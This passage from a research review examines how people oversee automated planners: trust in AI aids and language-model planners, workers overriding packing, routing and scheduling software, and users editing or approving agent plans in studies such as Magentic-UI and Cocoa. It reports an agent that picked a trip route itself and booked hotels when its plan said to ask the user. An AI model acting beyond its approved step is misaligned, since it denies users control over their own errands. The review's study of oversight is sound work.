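The study had 105 participants in seven groups of 15. One group had no aid, and the other six each received one of the three kinds of message from an aid that was either always right or right about 85 percent of the time. After a tutorial and a practice game, everyone played two games with three meals each, one set in an Italian restaurant and one in an Asian restaurant. They then played another game without any aid. The researchers warned players that Molly might give poor advice and asked them to identify it.

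The program created a bad recommendation by replacing the best step with a random step from a later meal. The player would need that step eventually, so the recommendation didn't look absurd.

### Spotting a step that comes too soon

Suppose the salad is due at 20 and the veggie burger at 50, and the aid recommends chopping lettuce for the burger. Both dishes need lettuce, so the instruction looks sensible if the player isn't told which dish it is for. But a player who knows the lettuce is for the burger can see from the delivery times on the screen that the salad should come first. However, a player who refused every step for a later meal would also refuse good advice, such as putting the pasta water on while preparing a salad.

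Players followed good recommendations about equally often with all three kinds of message. In both games, players who saw subgoal messages avoided more bad recommendations, but the difference was significant only in the Asian restaurant game (p < 0.05 against each of the other two kinds of message). The paper shows the exact rates only in charts. The rates for bad recommendations are based on few decisions per person, since only about three in every 20 recommendations were bad. A player could also avoid a bad recommendation by chance, without recognising it as bad.

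The subgoal message probably helped because every bad step came too early, and the message named the meal, which players could check against its delivery time. In the flight-planning experiment, by contrast, comparing routes by turbulence made the bad route look better. A subgoal would be much less useful for spotting other kinds of fault. If the aid recommended taking the broth off the stove too soon, the message "for preparing the soup" would still be true and wouldn't reveal the mistake.

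### After the aid stopped working

In the fifth game, the players who had received subgoal messages delivered their meals with the least total delay, whether or not their aid had been reliable. Both subgoal groups did significantly better than the players who had received bare instructions from the unreliable aid. Das and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable aid can be a useful training tool if it gives subgoals.

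The results support a narrower claim, that people learn more from an unreliable aid with subgoals than from the same aid without them. They don't show that the aid is worth using for training, because the paper reports no significant difference in performance between people who practised with the subgoal version and people who practised without an aid.

The delays in the two games with the aid are harder to interpret. Players given subgoals by the reliable aid did significantly better than players given causal-link chains by the unreliable aid. In one game, they also did significantly better than players given bare instructions by the unreliable aid. These comparisons change both the message and the quality of the advice. The paper reports no significant difference in delay between messages from equally reliable aids while people were using them. The test statistics also imply 108 participants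 in one of these games and 74 in the fifth game, although 105 people took part.

In a separate experiment, 20 people watched 25 short clips of the chef and chose the message that best helped them understand the next step. They significantly preferred subgoals to both alternatives. All the clips showed good steps, so we don't know whether people would also prefer the message that is most useful when the advice is bad.

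### Four planners and a robot with two grippers

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a language model with a classical planner in a preliminary study of 30 people recruited online. In each problem, a robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms. Participants saw where the balls started, where they had to end up, and a plan written in plain sentences. They could check the plan by tracking where each ball was. For instance, a plan fails if it tells the robot to pick up ball 2 in room 2 while the ball is still in room 3.

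Each person judged two plans from each of four planners, in random order. The classical planner, Fast Downward, was always right. The other three were versions of a planner based on the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were right. One version gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let people choose a line and have the model rewrite the plan from there.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after reading a plan, and again after receiving more information. For the classical planner and the plan-only version, this information was a message that the plan was correct or wrong, which people saw only after accepting or rejecting the plan. For the other two versions, it was the explanation or the rewritten plan, which people read before deciding.

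| Planner | Correct decisions (of 2) | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 1.76 | 5.68 | 6.27 |
| Language model, plan only | 1.52 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | – | – |
| Language model with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.12 | 4.45 |

Trust ratings for the version with explanations did not differ significantly from those for the plan alone. The ratings for the version with explanations appear only in a chart in the paper.

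Chen and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the plans mattered most for both trust and accuracy. The evidence on trust is strong, as people trusted the classical planner much more than the language model, both before and after they learned whether the plan was right (p < 0.001 for both). This was a sensible response to a planner that was always right, but it doesn't show whether people trusted the language model's good plans more than its bad ones.

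The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The averages in the table fit 29 people rather than 30, which gives 58 decisions per planner. People decided correctly 51 times with the classical planner and 44 times with the language model's plan alone (p = 0.071). If they had accepted every plan, they would have been right 58 times with the classical planner and 29 times with the language model. A general tendency to accept plans could therefore explain the whole difference, and the paper doesn't give separate figures for right and wrong plans.

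### Explanations that contained the answer

With explanations, people decided correctly 51 times out of 58, significantly more than the 44 times with the plan alone (p = 0.020). But people who got an explanation read in it whether the plan was right before they decided. If the plan was wrong, they also read why, for example that the robot had failed to move ball 4 to room 1. People who saw only the plan had to decide without this information.

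The experiment therefore can't show that the reasons helped, because a message saying only "this plan is wrong" might have worked just as well. More surprisingly, people still made seven wrong decisions even though they had been shown the answer. Some may not have read it, or may not have believed it.

The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, so every wrong plan came with an accurate account of its fault. A language model that has just produced a wrong plan can't be relied on to explain the fault accurately. Plan-checking software could reliably identify the step that fails, but it could then also reject the plan without asking anybody. The experiment didn't include any faults that such software misses, like the roadworks on the van's route.

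Explanations had no significant effect on trust. This could be a good result, because an honest explanation should raise trust in a right plan and lower it in a wrong one, and these changes could cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues mention that explanations may have helped people calibrate their trust in this way. Separate averages for trust in right plans and trust in wrong plans would show whether they did.

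### Whether rewriting the plan raised trust

When people could have the plan rewritten, their trust rose from 4.12 to 4.45, while trust in the version with only a plan fell from 3.97 to 3.85. Chen and colleagues think this may be a sign of overtrust, since the same model wrote and rewrote the plan. People decided correctly only 40 times out of 58 after rewriting, but neither this result nor the difference in trust was statistically significant.

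The design could also have produced the difference in trust. People who saw only the plan learned whether it was correct before their second rating, and half of the time they learned that it was wrong. People who had the plan rewritten saw a new plan but no verdict. Their trust may have held up because nobody had told them about the failures. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to give both groups the verdict, or neither.

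The study used only two plans per planner and one kind of puzzle. Chen and colleagues call it preliminary and propose larger studies with more problems.

### Stacking blocks with GPT-4's suggestions

An earlier experiment, reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), gave people a language model's plan without any explanation. It used Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which coloured blocks must be arranged in a certain stack and only a block with nothing on top of it can move. With three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems, or 34 percent, after seeing one example. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39, or 78 percent, found a valid plan.

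The researchers then gave one problem each to 97 other people, 48 of whom also saw a plan from GPT-4. In the instructions, they warned these 48 that the AI could make mistakes and recommended using pen and paper. Participants in both groups earned an extra dollar if their plan succeeded and lost 50 cents if it failed.

The suggestions made no detectable difference to how many people solved the problem (p = 0.22), how long they took (p = 0.92) or how demanding they found it (p = 0.52). Three of the 48 participants mistook a wrong suggestion for a correct one, and two of them submitted it. Valmeekam and colleagues see this as a sign that people may rely too readily on such suggestions.

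If GPT-4 was right as often here as in the larger test, about 32 of the 48 people saw a wrong plan, and about nine in ten of those people recognised the error. They had no explanation, but they had the complete rules and could try each move on paper. Checking a short plan this way takes about as much work as finding one, which may be why the suggestions saved no time.

The same paper also shows that the wording of a language model's answer can reveal little about whether the answer is right. The researchers replaced the names of Blocksworld's actions with unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast", and had plan-checking software report each error to GPT-4. In one exchange, GPT-4 produced six invalid plans in a row, apologizing before each new attempt, and then declared the goal impossible. In ordinary Blocksworld terms, block A was on B, D was on C, and the goal was to put C on A. This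 can be done in four steps: lift D, put it down, pick up C and stack it on A.

### What better language models change

GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025), the two best language models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved an average of 63.4 percent of problems across five kinds of planning task. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5 performed about as well as leading classical planners on newly written tasks, while the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive with the best of these planners even when the tasks contained no meaningful names. Without examples, GPT-4 had solved 210 Blocksworld problems with the original names but only one when researchers disguised them.

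The results on people may not have dated in the same way. Participants in the Blocksworld experiment probably saw a wrong suggestion about two times out of three, and they had been warned. Someone who sees one wrong plan in 50 may stop checking and miss it, and that plan may be longer than four steps. A better planner also doesn't fix errors in the planning model.

### When a wrong answer comes with a good argument

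*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. It used difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry instead of plans. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. Each judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong.

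One group saw only the answers. Each other group also saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A second language model wrote the arguments for wrong answers as well as right ones, so a wrong answer could come with an equally fluent argument.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
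|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. People who saw the full trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, and they told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. The group with arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but also fewer right ones than the group with the trace. Whether the trace or the two-sided arguments are better depends on how much harm a wrong answer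 does.

The differences are also small for groups of this size. If arguments for and against had no effect on how often people accept wrong answers, a gap at least as large as the one between 46.9 and 54.2 percent would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time. This rough calculation treats each person's four judgements as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

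People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanation protected them from accepting wrong answers. Those who saw the one-sided argument rated it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 percent of cases, the highest rate for any explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers. Those who saw arguments on both sides rated them helpful in 72 percent of cases.

Arguments for and against might be more useful for a plan than for an exam question, because the person judging the plan often knows something that the program doesn't. For example, the program could object that the van's shortest route depends on a 10-minute drive from the school to the pharmacy. A driver who has seen the roadworks would know at once that this objection is serious, while a high-school graduate can't do much with an objection to a step in a physics problem.

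## Workers who may override a schedule, a packing instruction or a route

A warehouse packer, store manager or courier works with the same planner every day and often has better information about the shelves or streets than the planner. People in laboratory experiments, by contrast, usually judge a few plans from a planner they have never used before. Many employers let these workers override the plan, and company records can cover millions of such decisions, far more than any experiment in the earlier sections. But the records rarely show what would have happened if the worker had followed the plan, so counting overrides is much easier than finding out whether they helped.

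### Switching to a larger box

In the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, a program tells packers which box to use for an order, which items go into it and in what sequence. It is designed to leave as little empty space in the boxes as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that these changes slowed packing.

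The researchers distinguish two reasons for such changes. In an "information deviation", the worker has information that the program lacks and has a better solution. For example, the recorded size of a kettle might leave out its handle, so the kettle doesn't fit in the prescribed box. In a "complexity deviation", the prescribed packing would work, but the worker can't or won't follow it exactly. According to Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, this can happen when an order has many items or oddly shaped ones.

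An information deviation calls for correcting data such as the recorded size of the kettle. A complexity deviation can also point to a gap in the planning model. The program counted empty space as a cost, but not the effort of fitting eleven awkward objects into a box with no room to spare. A worker who takes a larger box for convenience may therefore save the company money.

Sun and colleagues built the workers' expected behaviour into the program and tested the result:

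1. They used machine learning to predict for which packages a worker was likely to switch to a larger box. They called these "targeted packages".
2. For targeted packages, the new program changed the instruction in advance and prescribed a larger box.
3. They randomly assigned each order to the new program or the old one. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and, as Sun and colleagues report, involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages.
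4. They compared targeted packages under the two programs.

With the old program, workers switched to a larger box for 29.5 percent of targeted packages, about five times the overall rate of changes, so the predictions identified the difficult orders fairly well. With the new program, they switched for 23.8 percent, and the average packing time for targeted packages fell by 4.5 percent. Because orders were assigned to the programs at random, this is strong evidence that the new instructions caused the improvement. The average time saved across all the warehouse's packages would be smaller, since the program changed the instructions only for targeted ones. Olin Blog reports that the method could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, even though it may use more cardboard.

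The source of the time saving is less clear. The new program prevented 5.7 switches per hundred targeted packages. If that alone explained the saving, each switch would have added about 79 percent of the time needed to pack an average package (4.5 ÷ 5.7). This is possible if workers often had to unpack a half-filled box. But some of the saving probably came from packages that workers would otherwise have squeezed into the small box as instructed, and that were quicker to pack in a large one.

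With the old program, workers kept the program's box size or chose a smaller one for about 70 of every 100 targeted packages. If the new program prescribed a larger box for all 100, it used extra cardboard on many packages that would have fitted in a smaller one. The experiment therefore shows that anticipating what workers would do was useful, but not that every worker who had switched boxes was right to.

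### Couriers and the nearest stop

Drivers change their plans much more often than Alibaba's packers do. In a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Li and Phillips studied a large soft-drinks company's deliveries in Mexico and the United States. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, in Supply Chain Management Review, reports that three out of four deliveries over one year did not follow the planned sequence.

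Such a figure can make the disagreement look larger than it is. Suppose a plan sends a driver from a depot to stops A, B, C, D and E in that order and back to the depot, but the driver saves C for last. The driver has moved only one of the five stops but skipped three of the six planned legs: B to C, C to D and E to the depot.

Li and Phillips found that on routes with more customers, drivers were more likely to leave the planned sequence and to add distance by doing so. Surveys suggest that drivers tend to repeat familiar routes and rely on past experience. A driver may choose a familiar route because it avoids a street where nobody can park, or just because it is familiar, and the order of the stops doesn't show which.

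In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used records of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai to study why couriers depart from the fastest route. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed a route themselves. They predicted travel times with machine learning, found the order of the remaining stops with the least total travel time, and compared the first stop in that order with the one the courier chose. Whenever a courier went somewhere else, they recomputed the route from there. The couriers may never have seen such a route, so the study can show how they choose their stops, but not how they respond to a planner's advice.

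The couriers strongly preferred nearby stops. Distance influenced their choice more than travel time did, especially during rush hour and when they still had many packages to deliver. Always going to the nearest stop can waste time even on a single street. Suppose a courier has one stop 3 minutes to the west and two stops to the east, 2 and 8 minutes away. Going to the nearest remaining stop each time means 2 minutes east, 5 west and 11 east, or 18 in total. Starting with the western stop takes 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 minutes.

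The couriers' routes were on average 91 percent longer than the computed ones in predicted travel time. A few very long routes raised that average, and the median was 54 percent. Actual travel times also exceeded the predictions by 98 percent on average and 51 percent at the median. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this as a sign that the couriers did not know more about the traffic than the algorithm could predict.

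That may be true of traffic, but predictions that fall so far short may also leave out things such as breaks or the search for a parking space. Couriers may also know things that have nothing to do with driving. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention that a courier may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit an office when someone is there to take the parcel. They also cite an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of packages need a second delivery. If travel time is the only measure, a detour that prevents a second trip counts as waste, so the 91 percent probably overstates how wasteful the couriers' choices are.

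Departing from the computed route reduced performance more for inexperienced couriers than for experienced ones. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a similar result from a 2018 study of radiologists, who departed from the prescribed order of scans to read quick cases sooner and group similar ones. This lowered their productivity overall, but experienced radiologists did it more often and were still more productive than less experienced ones. In both jobs, experienced people may do better partly because they know when a change is worthwhile, but they probably also work faster whatever the order.

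### Store managers who change the shifts

A staff scheduling program for shops forecasts customer numbers and assigns employees to shifts to match. The manager may know that a cashier has an exam on Thursday or that a street festival will close the road. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, studied managers who can override such a program. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, presents managers' overrides as a way to increase a store's labour productivity.

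Figures on how often managers override schedules need more caution. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics* cites a Harvard Business write-up of a study of 99 million shifts, in which managers overrode the program's schedule for 84 percent. Indeavor, which sells scheduling software, blames the overrides on poor data, such as outdated records of employees' skills and absences. That explanation is plausible, but a high override rate alone can't confirm it. Starting a shift 15 minutes later and giving it to another worker may both count as overrides, and neither change necessarily improved the schedule.

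Habit and useful knowledge are also hard to separate here. Kwon argues, from work with Raman, that inconsistent schedules can make employees late or absent more often. A manager who gives a cashier the same Tuesday morning shift every week, whatever the forecast, may therefore be helping the cashier get to work on time, even if the manager has never thought about it that way. The choice looks like habit, and a program that counts only wages and expected customers would rate it as wasteful.

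Some overrides serve a different goal from the planner's. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes managers who could overrule a model that recommended which products a store should stock. When they overrode it, they chose to stock less 7 percent of the time for company-owned stores and 37 percent of the time for independently owned stores, in line with the owners' preferences. The independent stores often went without products that would probably have sold, so the overrides hurt sales. An owner who has to pay for unsold goods might still prefer the smaller selection, just as the van's owner preferred a longer route that ended earlier.

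The best evidence that workers' knowledge can help comes from stock control rather than shift scheduling. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) describes a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, profits rose by 4.92 percent on average when people could adjust the forecasts that the inventory program used. Products with a short sales history were among those that benefited most, which makes sense because the program had little data on them.

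The people at the car-parts chain corrected an input and let the program do the calculation. The drone operators who placed a search task in a neglected area did much the same under far greater time pressure. A manager could enter the street festival as a change in expected customers, and the program would then adjust all the shifts consistently. If the manager moves the shifts by hand instead, the festival will still be missing from the forecast when the program makes the next schedule.

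### Repairing the model from logged overrides

Suppose the van's planner sends it from the school to the pharmacy every day, and the log shows that the driver went to the café in between on 50 of the last 60 rounds. The planner's developers know which part of the route to examine, but they don't know what to change, because the driver may be avoiding the roadworks or may just like to have coffee at that time.

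If the drive from the school to the pharmacy took 40 minutes on the other ten rounds, the developers should replace the 10 minutes in the planning model. But if the driver had avoided that road on all 60 rounds, the log would contain no times for it. In a theoretical paper summarized in the special issue's introduction, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show that people who keep overriding a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are. The developers could check times from other vehicles, ask drivers to explain each change, or send the van along the planned route on a few randomly chosen days when a delay would do little harm.

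An override may not express a judgement. In a 2025 study of hotel pricing, described in the same introduction, managers could accept a recommended price or keep the old one. They changed prices too rarely because doing so took effort, and the hotels lost revenue even though the managers knew useful things that the program did not. A log that counted each unchanged price as a rejected recommendation would make the program look worse than it was.

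Once developers know the reason for a pattern of overrides, they can correct a fact in the planning model, such as the length of a drive, or add a constraint, as the delivery company DHL does when it identifies moves between stops that are impossible in practice. If workers avoid a step because it is tiring or slow, developers can count that effort against the step in the model. If the workers are mistaken, developers should leave the model as it is, and an explanation may be more useful.

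A program that copies every frequent override would skip this diagnosis and, in Shanghai, learn to send couriers to the nearest stop. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a more careful proposal from Amazon's routing challenge, which is to learn from the routes of effective drivers. This still requires a measure of effectiveness that includes failed deliveries and parking as well as driving time.

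A planner can also allow for overrides without treating them as correct. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2024), whose work is covered in the special issue's introduction, compute advice that still performs well if the person follows only part of it. For a courier, that could mean avoiding a route that begins with a long drive and saves time only if the courier follows it to the end. A slightly longer route that couriers will follow may work better in practice.

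### Whether permission to adjust makes people accept a schedule

Some overrides may come from a general reluctance to use algorithms, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people relied less on an algorithm after learning that it made mistakes. In 2018, they reported that people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily when they could adjust its output. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe this as evidence that having some control over an algorithm makes people more likely to follow it.

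Workers' reluctance to follow algorithms is often more selective than the term "aversion" suggests. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that people who plan for future demand react more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than from traditional models, but adjust the forecasts less as the algorithm improves. In a 2023 study, also covered by the special issue's introduction, ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow advice on where to go if it contradicted their own experience or what other drivers were doing. Experience can mislead, but using it to judge advice is different from rejecting the advice because it comes from a computer.

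Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments used forecasts, and the result may not carry over to schedules. Raising a sales forecast from 100 to 105 changes one number by a known amount, but a small change to a schedule can have large effects elsewhere in it. Swapping the van's last two stops to avoid a wait added 25 minutes of driving, and moving one astronaut's run broke another rule. Permission to adjust a schedule might still make people more willing to use it, but their changes could make it much worse. A proper test would give workers the same schedules with and without permission to change them, and measure how willingly they used them and how well the day went. None of the field studies here did this.

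People may also adjust too much or too little. In three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), described in the special issue's introduction, people tended to combine their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving their own about the same weight whether or not they had information that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they had useful extra information and not closely enough when they had none. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. A staff scheduling program could, for example, state that it has allowed for public holidays but has no information about road closures.

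Taking away the power to override would remove both kinds of mistake, along with any useful corrections. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), a newsletter report based on Business Insider's account of internal documents and messages, describes managers who override, disable or dodge new staffing software. The program rechecks staffing every few minutes and flags workers who should move to a busier part of the warehouse. Amazon plans stricter enforcement, which would make managers comply more often. This would be sensible only if most of their overrides do harm, and the report does not establish that they do.

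When San Francisco's school district changed its school start times, it gave officials a different kind of control by letting them choose among complete schedules. The special issue's introduction describes a 2025 paper by Lian and colleagues, whose program let the officials explore thousands of nearly optimal schedules and compare them on transport costs, policy rules and the preferences of the people affected. The officials could act on preferences that were missing from the planning model without the risk of making a good schedule worse by editing it. The new start times save $5 million a year and improved satisfaction among those affected. The district had no comparison group that received a single finished schedule, so nobody knows how much having a choice contributed to acceptance of the result.

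## Editing and approving the plans of language-model agents

Couriers and packers carry out a planner's instructions themselves, so they can deviate at any step. A language-model agent carries out its own plan through software tools, such as a web browser or a banking service, so its user has to step in before or during the work. Many agents therefore show their plan first and wait for approval. The study by He and colleagues described in the first section, in which participants trusted nearly every plan, also tested whether letting people edit the plan or approve each action helps.

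### Six errands for an agent

The 248 participants worked in four groups of 60 to 64. One group only watched an agent plan and carry out six tasks. Another approved its actions one at a time, a third edited its plans, and the fourth did both. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, and used simulated versions of a bank, an airline and other services.

People who edited plans could add, delete, reword or split steps. People who approved actions saw each one with its details, such as the time of an alarm. They could approve it, send the agent a comment to make it try again, or choose another action and fill in the details themselves.

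The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Participants answered whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues then calculated calibrated trust in the plan as

CTₚ = [trust = yes and quality = 5] + [trust = no and quality < 5]

where each bracket counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The average was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups, and people who could edit the plans scored about as low on the flawed ones as people who could not. The chance to edit a plan therefore did not noticeably help people recognise that it was flawed.

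The table shows the group that only watched. Nobody in this group could change a plan, so the trust figures follow from the calibrated-trust scores.

| Task | Plan quality | People who trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy euros and sell dollars | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 2. Pay off a credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 3. Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Set and change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
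| 5. Book flights there and back | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust hardly varied across tasks, although the results ranged from almost always right to always wrong. They trusted the plans for the first three tasks about as often as those for the last three, even though other people had rated the first three as riskier in an earlier test.

The table also shows a weakness in the formula. The credit-card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, but the agent usually produced the correct result. The plan for Japan had the top rating, but the agent almost always carried it out incorrectly. The formula counts trust in the credit-card plan as wrong and trust in the Japan plan as right, although the question was about the outcome.

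### What editing did to the plans

| Task | Plan quality before and after editing | Correct results: only watched | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Currency | 2.0, then 2.3 to 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2. Credit card | 3.0, then 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| 3. Repair | 3.0, then 2.7 to 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| 4. Alarm | 5.0, then 4.3 to 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
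| 5. Flights | 5.0, then 4.6 to 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| 6. Japan | 5.0, then 4.6 to 4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8, then 3.6 to 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved the plan and the results in the currency task, where the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The original plan put both transactions under one numbered step. In this study, the agent turned each numbered step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step would have solved the problem, but only about one in eight of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result.

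The tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan would have looked complete to anyone who had not fully absorbed it, because it listed both transactions in the right order. He and colleagues point out that other agents can take several actions for one step. The flaw therefore comes from the study's format, and the result is weak evidence of how well people find mistakes in other agents' plans.

Editing made the three sound plans significantly worse on average. These plans already had the top rating, so editing could only lower the rating or leave it unchanged. The researchers had also written the requests, so participants had no preferences of their own to add. Someone booking their own flight might usefully add a preferred airline, but that edit would not raise this rating. Some of the damage was real, though, because editing also significantly reduced the share of correct results in the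 alarm task.

People used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times. Some found the plans far too detailed, and someone who deleted a line that looked redundant may have removed a time or an amount that the agent needed. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report which edits made plans worse. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Nobody could have produced that many without editing, so excluding them makes editing look slightly better than it was.

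### Approving one action at a time

The plan for Japan called for the agent to show the user the possible routes and ask them to choose one. When nobody checked its actions, the agent chose a route itself, usually one that did not match the request, and then booked hotels for it. Approving each action let people stop this, and it raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent with the original plan. This was the only task in which approving actions significantly improved the results.

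He and colleagues conclude that checking the execution brings more consistent benefits than editing the plan. The averages support this only modestly. Approving actions made almost no difference when the plan was unedited (53 percent correct, compared with 54 without approval), but raised correct results from 47 to 56 percent when people had edited the plan. The four groups' averages did not differ significantly.

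Approving actions also didn't help people judge the final result. A second calibrated-trust score, which measured whether people trusted correct results and distrusted wrong ones, averaged between 0.64 and 0.66 in every group. People with more experience of automatic assistants scored slightly lower on it.

Editing plans significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving actions increased effort. Editing also reduced people's confidence in the plans, and approving actions reduced their confidence in the results. Lower confidence was reasonable because half of the plans were flawed, but it did not help people identify which plans to doubt.

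GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates can't be used to estimate how often agents fail today. Participants also had much less reason to be careful in a simulation. They earned an extra 5 pence for each good plan and each correct result, and could not lose their savings through a mistake. They could not return to the plan once the agent had started, and one participant wrote that they would rather plan, test, observe and then plan again.

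### Accepting a plan in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets people return to the plan while the agent is working. The user sees a numbered list of steps in ordinary language and can rewrite a step, type a message asking for a change, or have the agent write a new plan. The agent starts work only after the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

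The agent then works in a browser that the user can watch on the same screen. The user can pause the agent at any time or take over the browser, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. If the agent concludes that the plan no longer works, it writes a new one for the user to approve.

Magentic-UI also asks for approval of some individual actions. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The program always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because it could do anything from opening a menu to buying a pizza, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

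On 162 questions from GAIA, a standard test for agents, Magentic-UI answered 30.3 percent correctly on its own and 51.9 percent with help from a language model playing the user. The simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, but it also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks, when the agent had none. This could account for most of the gain, so the test doesn't show how much the feedback on plans contributed. It also can't show whether real people would notice a bad plan or have a correct one to replace it.

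Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each had three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices at an aquarium. At least seven edited a plan before accepting it, usually to add a personal preference. Ten changed part of a plan while the agent was working, with mixed success, and three were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their changes.

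This suggests that people edit plans mainly to say what they want rather than to point out mistakes. People know their own preferences best, but may know little about what the agent can do. One participant said they were lenient with the plans because they didn't yet understand how the system worked.

Several people also noticed errors and let them pass. One saw that the agent was taking the aquarium's prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. Accepting five recipes is sensible if finding the sixth takes more effort than it is worth, but a wrong ticket price could change which ticket the family buys.

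Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought the agent shouldn't ask before putting something in a shopping cart, because they could still take it out. Three found it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after requesting the change themselves, although this approval is a useful check on whether the agent has understood the request.

The study doesn't measure how often people accept a plan unread. All the participants were new to Magentic-UI, knew researchers were watching, and had been encouraged to think aloud, so they probably paid more attention to the plans than they would after a month of routine use.

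### Sharing out the steps in Cocoa

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets scientists do some of a plan's steps themselves, rather than only accept or edit the plan and leave all the work to the agent. A scientist highlights a question in their project notes, and the agent proposes several plans, with steps such as finding papers or comparing their methods. The scientist picks one, edits it like any other list in the document, and assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. If a change makes the later steps pointless, Cocoa replaces them.

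In Cocoa, the scientist can run all the steps or stop after each one to correct its result, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises them. The agent also stops whenever it reaches a step that the scientist has kept to do themselves. Cocoa has no single button for approving the whole plan.

Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects and compared it with a chat window connected to the same agent. They completed 86 steps with Cocoa and edited 28 of them, about a third. They reassigned 15 steps, added 12 and deleted four.

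| | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the agent's results | 33.6% | 54.1% |
| Time spent correcting results or asking the agent to correct them | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Median rating, easy to steer (of 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Median rating, easy to use (of 5) | 4 | 4.5 |
| Median rating, useful (of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

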